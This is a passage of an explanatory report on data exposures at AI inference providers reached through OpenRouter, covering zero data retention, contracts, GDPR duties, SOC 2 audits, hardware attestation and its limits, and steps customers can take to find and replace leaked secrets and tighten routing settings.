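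OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held a limited set of data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access this data.

The case is good evidence that zero data retention (ZDR) can limit the data a court order reaches. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's ZDR systems worked, because that claim comes from OpenAI. It does not settle whether a court could order a company to start recording ZDR requests.

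### What OpenRouter promises in its own contract

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), dated 26 August, requires the company to send ZDR requests only to providers that its registry lists as eligible. The listing reflects the policy that a provider has published or described to OpenRouter, and OpenRouter expressly does not guarantee that the provider follows it. If a listed provider secretly saved a prompt, OpenRouter would still have met this requirement.

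Within the general limits of its terms, OpenRouter accepts liability for its subprocessors, the companies it uses to process customers' personal data. It is less clear how this liability applies to the companies that run the models. The definition of a subprocessor seems broad enough to include them, but OpenRouter excludes them from its promise to give 30 days' notice of new subprocessors.

The agreement also counts account passwords as sensitive data that customers should not send to OpenRouter unless both sides agree otherwise. A customer whose coding assistant sent a password in a prompt may therefore have broken the agreement too, which would weaken a claim for damages.

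OpenRouter promises to report any loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, including one at a subprocessor, within 72 hours of learning of it. Novita says its exposure ended on 11 November. If OpenRouter knew about that disclosure then, its deadline was 14 November. Its MiniMax emails had gone out by 21 November, but OpenRouter has not said when it found out, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the deadline.

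Some customers may not have this contract. OpenRouter says in a help article that the agreement applies only to enterprise accounts, but the August text takes effect for anyone who accepts terms that include it. The help article may be out of date.

Comparing contracts could have caught one of the November failures. Atlas Cloud deliberately sent requests to MiniMax, so a reviewer who asked for both companies' terms could have checked whether MiniMax had promised what Atlas Cloud was promising its customers. The same review would probably have missed Novita's routing error, because Novita's paperwork described how requests were supposed to be routed.

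### Data protection duties along a chain of resellers

European Union law adds duties that a company can't remove by writing a weaker contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them.

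Suppose a Dutch travel agency uses OpenRouter to answer guests' emails. The agency is the controller and OpenRouter its processor. If OpenRouter sends an email to Novita and Novita forwards it to MiniMax, two more processors join the chain. Article 28 then requires the following:

- The agency may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and needs a binding contract with OpenRouter.
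- OpenRouter needs the agency's written permission to engage another processor. If the permission is general, OpenRouter must announce changes so that the agency can object.
- Each further processor must accept the same data protection duties by contract. If one fails, the processor that engaged it remains fully liable.
- OpenRouter must give the agency the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits.

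OpenRouter's decision not to announce new model providers seems to conflict with the duty to announce changes, if those providers are its processors. Customers can exclude providers in their settings, which OpenRouter could cite in its defense, but they can't use that setting to exclude MiniMax as a hidden partner of Novita.

*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), from the board of European data protection authorities (EDPB), covers long chains of processors. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, processors must give the controller details of every company down the chain. The law firm HSF Kramer adds, in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, that the controller must have each company's name, address and contact person readily available at all times. The travel agency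 could not have met that standard if nobody had told it about MiniMax.

Breach reports pass back up the chain one company at a time. Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", and the controller then normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the authority. If MiniMax, Novita and OpenRouter each took two days to pass on the report, the agency would receive it on day six and the authority might not hear until day nine. The European Commission has proposed extending the 72 hours to 96, but this was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

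Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data counts as a controller for that use. If MiniMax's link scanning opened guests' private links for the company's own security programme, a regulator could treat MiniMax as a controller, and it would need its own legal justification.

The GDPR protects only personal data, so it might not cover a stolen key to an empty cloud account. Where it does apply, it determines who is responsible for a leak, but nobody can report a forwarding arrangement they don't know about. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that the gateway deals with this by excluding from ZDR routing any operator that merely reports which provider it uses, because Tangle can't verify the report. A similar rule at OpenRouter would have reduced capacity somewhat but kept ZDR prompts away from resellers whose onward routes nobody had checked.

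### What a SOC 2 audit tests

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls, the procedures it uses to protect its systems. The company describes its system and chooses the controls, and the accountant assesses them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a customer interested in retention has to check whether the company included them.

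For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might select 25 server changes and check that a second engineer approved each one.

An audit that tests only a sample can miss failures. If engineers skip a required approval for 5% of changes, a random sample of 25 changes will include no skipped approvals about 28% of the time, because 0.95²⁵ is about 0.28. An audit also covers only the controls in its scope, so an auditor can confirm that a company deletes its main request log every night without checking a separate security log that stores links.

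Audit reports have two other limits that matter for the November cases. A company can leave its subcontractors' controls out of its report, so a clean report on a reseller may reveal little about the company that runs the model. If an audit period ended on 30 September, the auditor did not test how the controls worked during the late October theft.

An audit had a better chance of preventing Together's incident than any of the others. Companies commonly have controls that keep customers' data out of test systems and passwords out of public code. An auditor who tested both controls might have found the prompt samples or the weak handling of credentials, although random sampling could have missed them.

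OpenRouter lists a "SOC 2 Type II control framework" among its security measures. This describes the procedures it follows, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor has tested them over a period of time.

### How protected hardware proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protection Phala sells, encrypts a program's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating the company that runs a chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

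Encryption alone would not help a distant customer, who can't see whether the server has a TEE or what software is inside it. Remote attestation provides this information. A typical design works like this:

1. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing a single line of code produces a completely different one.
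2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The customer's program sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the hash and the public key into a report, and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
4. The customer's program checks the signature, the firmware version and whether any debugging mode is on. The random number shows that the report is new, not a recording of an old one.
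5. The program compares the hash with the hash of the code that the provider has published.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the software inside that TEE can decrypt it.

The graphics chip that runs the model needs its own protection and report, or the prompt leaves the protected area as soon as the model starts processing it.

Attestation identifies the software a provider is running, but someone still has to read the code to learn what it does with prompts. If a provider secretly adds a line that saves every prompt, the hash changes and the customer's program sends nothing. But if the published code already contained that line, the hash would match and the provider would save the prompts.

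A router can ordinarily read every prompt it passes on, however good the provider's trusted execution environment (TEE) is. To prevent this, the customer's program would have to encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and leave just the routing instructions readable. If OpenRouter checks the TEE's attestation on the customer's behalf, the customer has to trust OpenRouter to do it properly.

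A strict attestation check should have caught Phala's unprotected server, because a server in developer bypass mode can't truthfully report that its protection is on. It could also have exposed Novita's forwarding, since MiniMax's servers would not have held the private key for a prompt encrypted to a Novita TEE. The check would not have stopped the intruder at NEAR AI, who exploited a flaw in software that the company meant to run.

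### Physical attacks and the cost of protection

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that TEEs are meant to withstand an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on a machine, but shows that an attacker with physical access to the hardware can get around that protection. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

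The attack works when a processor encrypts the same value at the same memory address in the same way each time, because an observer can then learn which encrypted pattern stands for which value. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from encrypted text to plain text for data with few possible values. For example, an attacker who knows that a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and has seen the pattern for each, can read each new value without breaking the encryption. Repeated observations can reveal a secret key.

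According to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*, the stolen keys can include attestation keys, and their theft also puts Nvidia's protection for graphics chips at risk. A dishonest provider could buy one server, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign false reports for another, ordinary server that records every prompt.

Other work points the same way:

- Researchers at KU Leuven built a module for less than 50 euros that extracted sensitive information from protected servers. Their attack, Battering RAM, also requires access to the motherboard.
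- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on one generation of AMD server processors that needs only software. It extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, so an attacker could presumably make a vulnerable chip look fully updated.

AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for the attack, because it does not design its trusted execution environments to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. This limit is reasonable when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders, but it is serious when the customer distrusts the provider, who may own the server and can open it at leisure. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a protected machine is running in a known data centre,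 which would make it harder to pass off a server in a garage as a cloud machine.

Protection also slows computing, because the hardware has to encrypt and decrypt data moving between the processor, memory and graphics chip. The slowdown depends on how often data moves between them. If it were 10%, for example, a provider would need about 111 protected servers to do the work of 100 ordinary ones. Even this modest added cost would lead a marketplace that selects sellers by price to send requests to sellers without protection.

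### Whether only protected hardware deserves trust

Some people conclude that customers should trust only a TEE. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* comes close to this view, arguing that the most important level of privacy for sensitive work is one where the provider cannot access the data at all. One argument for this view is that attestation, unlike a contract or an audit report, can make a program refuse to send a prompt before anyone has misused it.

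Phala and NEAR AI both sell protected inference, but neither kept intruders out in November. A customer who chose either company for its hardware without checking the attestation or the code was relying on an unverified claim, much like a customer who relied on a zero data retention flag.

The "only hardware" rule is therefore too strong. Good attestation deserves more weight than a written promise if the customer's own program checks it on every connection, independent reviewers have read the code, and the operator is unlikely to tamper with the machine. Without those conditions, a well-run provider with a precise contract and a recent audit may be the safer choice. Unlike hardware, a contract can also make somebody pay damages after a leak.

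### Private Safety Processing

Providers also keep prompts to detect misuse, and better hardware does not remove that reason. Axios gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the same user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question may be innocent, but together they could suggest preparation for a cyberattack. A provider that deletes every prompt immediately can't connect the two conversations.

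OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Software examines related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal. OpenAI says its staff do not get access to the content even when the software flags it.

OpenAI now offers two versions with confusingly similar names. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires customers to keep the content in storage they control. Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and rules out human review unless the law requires it. The second version limits who can read the prompts, but it is not zero data retention.

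Both versions depend on the software that reads the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that hiding data from staff doesn't hide it from the company's systems, because software has to decrypt a prompt to scan it. TEEs could help by letting customers verify which scanner runs and what it can send out. In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali makes a similar case for confidential computing and remote attestation, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. For instance, every update changes the scanner's hash, so somebody has to review the new version before customers accept it.

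The ZDR version also still stores prompts, but on the customer's servers. A customer that previously kept no record of its prompts now has to maintain one, which an intruder could steal. In the New York Times case, OpenAI had no stored prompts from ZDR customers to preserve. Anthropic plans a similar system. When the comparison appeared, neither company had said whether a court could obtain such records from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

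## What customers can check and change

Customers can search their own records, cancel the secrets they sent and choose more carefully where later requests go, but they can't search a provider's servers. The steps below start with past requests, but a team that already knows a prompt contained a live key should replace the key before reading any logs.

### Finding requests to affected providers

OpenRouter does not delete activity logs on request, so records from June should still exist. Those records must link requests to providers, because OpenRouter named the providers in its MiniMax emails. A team that can't see which provider handled an old request can ask OpenRouter.

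The published notices give these starting points:

| Provider in the record | Models | Dates to check |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 | June and July, especially 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Novita | All MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | MiniMax M3, M2.7, M3.1 Flash | Any date before it stopped forwarding |
| StreamLake, or MiniMax itself | All MiniMax models | At least July to 22 October |
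| Phala | All | At least 1 to 11 November |

The table is incomplete because some affected providers had published nothing, as OpenRouter acknowledged. For little-known hosts not listed, a cautious team would check from mid-July, when the earliest known break-in took place.

The records may include providers that the team has never heard of. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter by default picks at random among the best providers and sends a small share of requests to much worse ones to see if they have improved. If a provider gets 1% of a model's traffic and each request is an independent draw, a customer who sends the model 300 requests has a 95% chance of reaching that provider at least once.

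The activity records don't show when a provider forwarded a request, so a request that Novita forwarded to MiniMax appears as a Novita request. The team should therefore also search by model, and assume that any request for a MiniMax model may have reached MiniMax until the provider confirms that it ran the model itself. If a provider failed after receiving the prompt and OpenRouter retried with another provider, the team also needs the name of the one that failed.

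### Searching the prompts and outputs

Next, the team needs the text of the requests. OpenRouter has a copy only if the customer had turned on logging. The customer's own application logs may also contain the text, and coding assistants often save conversations on the developer's computer.

Secret-scanning programs can search these files for recognisable patterns. An AWS access key ID usually starts with "AKIA", and a private key has a header line that identifies it. Passwords have no fixed format, so it helps to search for the text around them, such as "password" or the start of a database address. Private links need a separate search for the names of the firm's file-sharing services.

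Customers can use thieves' search lists to decide which files to check. hrbrmstr recorded machines requesting files such as `.env`, `.aws/credentials`, `.claude.json` and `.cursor/mcp.json` from decoy web servers. Programs and coding assistants keep keys in these files. If an assistant could read one of them, it may have put the contents in a prompt without the developer noticing.

Atlas Cloud tells customers to check outputs as well. A model that corrects a configuration file often repeats the whole file, including any password in it, and may also generate a new password that somebody then uses.

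If no copy of the text survives, the team can list the folders the assistant could read at the time and replace every secret in them. Some of those secrets will never have been sent out, but replacing a secret usually takes less work than finding out whether it leaked.

### Replacing secrets and checking their use

Replacing keys comes before investigating because thieves can use stolen keys quickly, as they did with the decoy keys in hrbrmstr's experiment. Keys stolen from prompts may go unused for longer, but the customer can't know how long.

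To avoid an outage, the team creates a new key, switches its programs to it, disables the old key and watches for anything that breaks. It deletes the old key a few days later. If the logs already show a stranger using the old key, the team should disable it immediately and accept the outage. The equivalent for a private link is to cancel it or move the document.

The team then checks who used each old secret, going back to the day it first appeared in a prompt. For most customers that means June 2026 or later, and 28 May for MiniMax models through Novita. AWS makes this harder than it sounds:

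- Its default event history covers only 90 days. On 5 December it reached back to 6 September, so it showed nothing from the summer.
- It records changes to the account, but not who downloaded files from storage, unless the customer had turned that on.
- The "last used" date for a key shows only the latest use, which is normally the customer's own program.

A log search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the logs cover the whole period and the relevant kind of access. The team should also look for users and keys that nobody at the firm created.

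### Deciding whom to tell

The team should write down when it learned of the exposure, because the legal deadlines described earlier run from that moment. It then has to establish whether the prompts contained personal data and whether any exposed secret gave access to a system that holds personal data. Exposure of a key to a patient database may have to be reported even if the prompt named nobody, though a key to an empty test account may not.

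Under OpenRouter's Data Processing Agreement, the customer's side remains responsible as controller, so OpenRouter's email to a customer doesn't count as notice to that customer's users or regulator. The customer's contracts with its clients may set a shorter deadline for notice than the law does, or require notice about source code that contains no personal data.

Public bodies may have broken a rule just by sending the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* cites Taiwan's October 2023 guidelines, which bar Executive Yuan staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. It also cites a July 2026 Hong Kong guide with a similar rule for external platforms. Mainland China bars AI services from unlawfully retaining records that identify a user, but the rule covers only services offered to the public there, so a foreign customer of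 MiniMax probably can't rely on it.

### Settings for new requests

A program can set its routing rules in the `provider` part of each request. This example uses the field names that OpenRouter documented in late November:

```json
{
  "model": "openai/gpt-5-mini",
  "input": "Hello",
  "provider": {
    "zdr": true,
    "data_collection": "deny",
    "only": ["azure"],
    "allow_fallbacks": false
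  }
}
```

| Field | If the customer leaves it out | What the example excludes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| `zdr` | No effect; account rules still apply | Endpoints outside the ZDR list | Safety Retention, unless the account or guardrail says "ZDR only" |
| `data_collection` | `allow` | Providers that OpenRouter believes collect user data | A provider may not follow its stated policy |
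| `only` | Any eligible provider | Every provider except Azure | Azure could pass the request on |
| `allow_fallbacks` | `true` | A second attempt at a backup provider | The request fails if Azure is down |

Setting both `zdr` and `data_collection` makes sense because the second is loosely defined. OpenRouter describes `deny` as excluding providers that "may store data", but the matching account setting as excluding those that store inputs for training. These descriptions don't make clear whether `deny` excludes a provider that keeps prompts only to look for abuse. OpenRouter also says its data policy tags reflect its best knowledge and are not a definitive source.

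Switching off training doesn't exclude providers that store prompts without training on them. OpenRouter has separate training settings for paid and free models, so a customer can switch off one and forget the other.

The `only` list does the most to limit who receives prompts. Rašić argues that OpenRouter customers have to vouch for exact providers and pin them, allowing no others. This is good advice, but the prompts of a customer who had pinned Novita for a MiniMax model would still have reached MiniMax. Before adding a provider, customers should ask whether it runs that model on its own servers.

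Three details of these lists are easy to get wrong:

- `order` sets a preference and excludes nobody. OpenRouter tries the listed providers and then moves on to others, unless fallbacks are off.
- A short provider name covers all its ordinary endpoints for a model. "google-vertex" matches every region, while "google-vertex/us-east5" matches one.
- A request can narrow the account's list of allowed providers but can't add to it. If the two lists have no provider in common, the request fails.

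Leaving fallbacks on is reasonable when `only` lists two trusted providers, because the backup must come from the same list. Turning fallbacks off makes sense for prompts so sensitive that an outage is better than a second company seeing them. A team that wants to keep a wide choice of providers can instead put the affected companies in `ignore`. OpenRouter adds them to the account's list of ignored providers, but this blocks only the companies the team already knows about.

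The `:floor` shortcut and sorting by price are also poor choices for sensitive prompts. Both make OpenRouter try the cheapest eligible provider first, and a provider's price doesn't indicate how it handles data.

### Confirming that a setting changes the route

Dragos recommends checking that privacy settings change where requests go. One successful request is weak evidence that a setting works. If Azure would receive 70% of the traffic without the setting, a request has a 70% chance of going there even when the program drops the setting. Ten independent requests would all go to Azure by chance only about 3% of the time.

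A better test is to send a request that should fail. For `only`, the team can name a provider that doesn't offer the model and expect a "not found" error. For `data_collection`, it can pick a model whose providers all collect data, since OpenRouter returns an error when no provider meets the requirement. For `zdr`, it can pick a model with no eligible endpoint. If any of these requests gets an answer, the setting being tested did not take effect.

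The test has to go through the real application, because a coding assistant may build its own requests and leave out the `provider` part. A programmer can also easily confuse `dataCollection`, the spelling in OpenRouter's TypeScript library, with `data_collection`, which a plain web request needs. It is safer to repeat the most important rules in the account settings, where they don't depend on any one program.

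The zero data retention (ZDR) flag doesn't cover web search and other outside services, so customers need to check those separately. OpenRouter's Advisor and Subagent tools do pass the provider rules on to the extra model requests they make.

None of these tests shows what Azure does with a prompt after receiving it.

### Planting canaries

Customers can copy the Dragos method on a small scale. The safest bait is an AWS key for a user with no permissions, in a separate account with no data. AWS logs attempts to use the key even though they achieve nothing. Tracebit supplies such keys and sends an alert when somebody tries one, and hrbrmstr used its community edition.

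A few precautions prevent false alarms:

1. Like Dragos, the team uses a different key for every prompt and records where it sent each one.
2. It puts the key in an invented configuration file, along with nothing real.
3. It turns off browsing and other tools, so that the model has no way to use the bait itself.
4. It tells the firm's security staff, and keeps the keys out of shared code where a colleague or scanner might try them.
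5. It keeps some extra keys unsent, to reveal a leak at the firm itself.

The number of prompts a test needs depends on how rare a leak the team wants to detect. If a system opens half of all links, roughly as MiniMax's did, a test with ten planted links would miss it only about once in 1,000 tries. By the detection formula given earlier, a team needs about 300 canaries for a 95% chance of detecting a provider that leaks 1% of prompts. At 5,000 tokens each and $0.30 per million tokens, those 300 prompts would cost 45 cents, so the main expense would be staff time.

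Short break-ins are harder to catch. If an intruder copies and uses everything for three hours on one day, three canaries a day sent at random times have a 33% chance of at least one falling in that window. Sending one every hour would certainly catch the intruder, but would take 2,400 prompts per provider over 100 days.

The team should keep monitoring for at least three months after the last prompt, because one provider in the Dragos test was still opening a link after more than two months.

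Dragos advises treating any use of a planted credential as an incident. The team first saves the log entry and checks that no colleague or internal scanner was responsible. It then blocks the provider for the whole account and replaces every real secret it has sent there, including those sent before the planted credential, because the intruder may already have had access. When the team reports the incident to the provider and OpenRouter, it should include only part of the planted credential, as Dragos did with MiniMax.

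A visit to a planted link needs the same checks but is not always as serious. If only links are visited, the team can stop sending sensitive prompts to that provider and ask for an explanation before replacing everything. Sending new canaries to the provider without going through OpenRouter helps show which company is responsible.

### Buying direct, running a gateway or running the model

| Option | Outside companies that can read prompts | Main cost | New risk |
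|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from the provider | The provider and anyone it forwards to | Separate contracts and code, no automatic backup | One company receives everything |
| Running a gateway | The same as when buying direct | Staff to run and update it | One server holds many keys |
| Running the model | None, if every cloud function is off | Hardware, staff and often a weaker model | The firm has to secure the model server |

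Dragos calls buying from a first-tier provider the option with the least exposure, but warns that data can still leak through sharing agreements or a break-in. Buying directly removes OpenRouter from the path, but buying MiniMax access from Novita would still have left MiniMax in it. A direct contract also does not automatically include zero retention, because OpenAI requires approval and Anthropic has a 30-day rule.

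A firm that wants one interface to many providers can run its own gateway, for example with the open-source program LiteLLM. This replaces the outside router with a server that the firm controls, but attackers have targeted such servers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks, including a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway, in which intruders collected credentials from AI systems exposed to the internet and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2026) notes that such a gateway may hold the keys for every model provider, its own master keys, database passwords and the routing rules. An intruder who can change those rules could presumably redirect the firm's prompts to any server.

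Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes two software flaws that together let an attacker run commands on a LiteLLM server without logging in, and cites reports that the ransomware group Qilin has used them. A gateway reachable only from a firm's own network, with prompt logging off and a spending limit on each key, is much safer than one open to the internet. But for a small firm with nobody to install updates, OpenRouter with a short list of allowed providers is probably the better choice.

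Customers can avoid sending data to outside companies by running the model on their own hardware. The free programs Ollama and llama.cpp can run models on an ordinary computer, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work elsewhere. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. The same money would buy about 23 billion tokens from a provider charging $0.30 per million. To use that many in three years, a firm would have to process 21 million tokens a day, or over 4,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each. At $3 per million, the machine would break even at about 420 such requests a day. Neither break-even figure includes electricity or staff, and the largest open models don't fit on a machine of this size. Dragos concludes that self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, which seems right.

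### A worked case with one live key

Suppose a small firm writes delivery software for a supermarket chain. On 14 July, one of its developers asked a coding assistant to fix an upload script. The script contained an AWS key that gave read and write access to 400 GB of delivery records, including names and addresses. The assistant used MiniMax M3 through OpenRouter. The firm had switched off training but had not required zero data retention (ZDR) or set a list of allowed providers.

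On Monday 23 November, the firm reads the news and checks its records. The conversation took 30 requests, 28 to Novita and two to Together AI. Each request included the script, so MiniMax may have received 28 copies from Novita. 14 July is also one of the days Together took samples.

The developer's computer still has the conversation, and the key in it still works after 132 days. The firm creates a new key, moves the upload service to it and disables the old one within an hour.

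The AWS event history goes back to 25 August and shows no unknown addresses, new users or new keys. But it doesn't cover the first 42 days, and the firm never turned on logging for downloads. The monthly bills give a little more evidence. The store normally sends out 20 GB a month, so a full copy to an outside computer would have raised one month's total to about 420 GB, and no month is above 25 GB. But that total might not reveal the theft of a few thousand records, or a copy made to another AWS account in the same region.

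The firm has no sign of theft but can't rule it out. It tells the supermarket chain the same day, because the chain is the controller of the delivery records and must decide whether to notify the regulator. The firm includes the dates, the providers, what the key gave access to and the gap in the logs.

The firm can't replace the source code as it replaced the key. An engineer rereads the script for anything else that would help an intruder and finds the address of an internal server and a comment about an unfixed bug, which the firm fixes that week.

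The new key can only add files to the store, not read them, and the script now fetches the key from a password store when it runs. In the account settings, the firm selects "ZDR only" and allows two providers that have confirmed in writing that they run the models themselves. The developer then asks the assistant for a model that neither provider offers, and gets an error.
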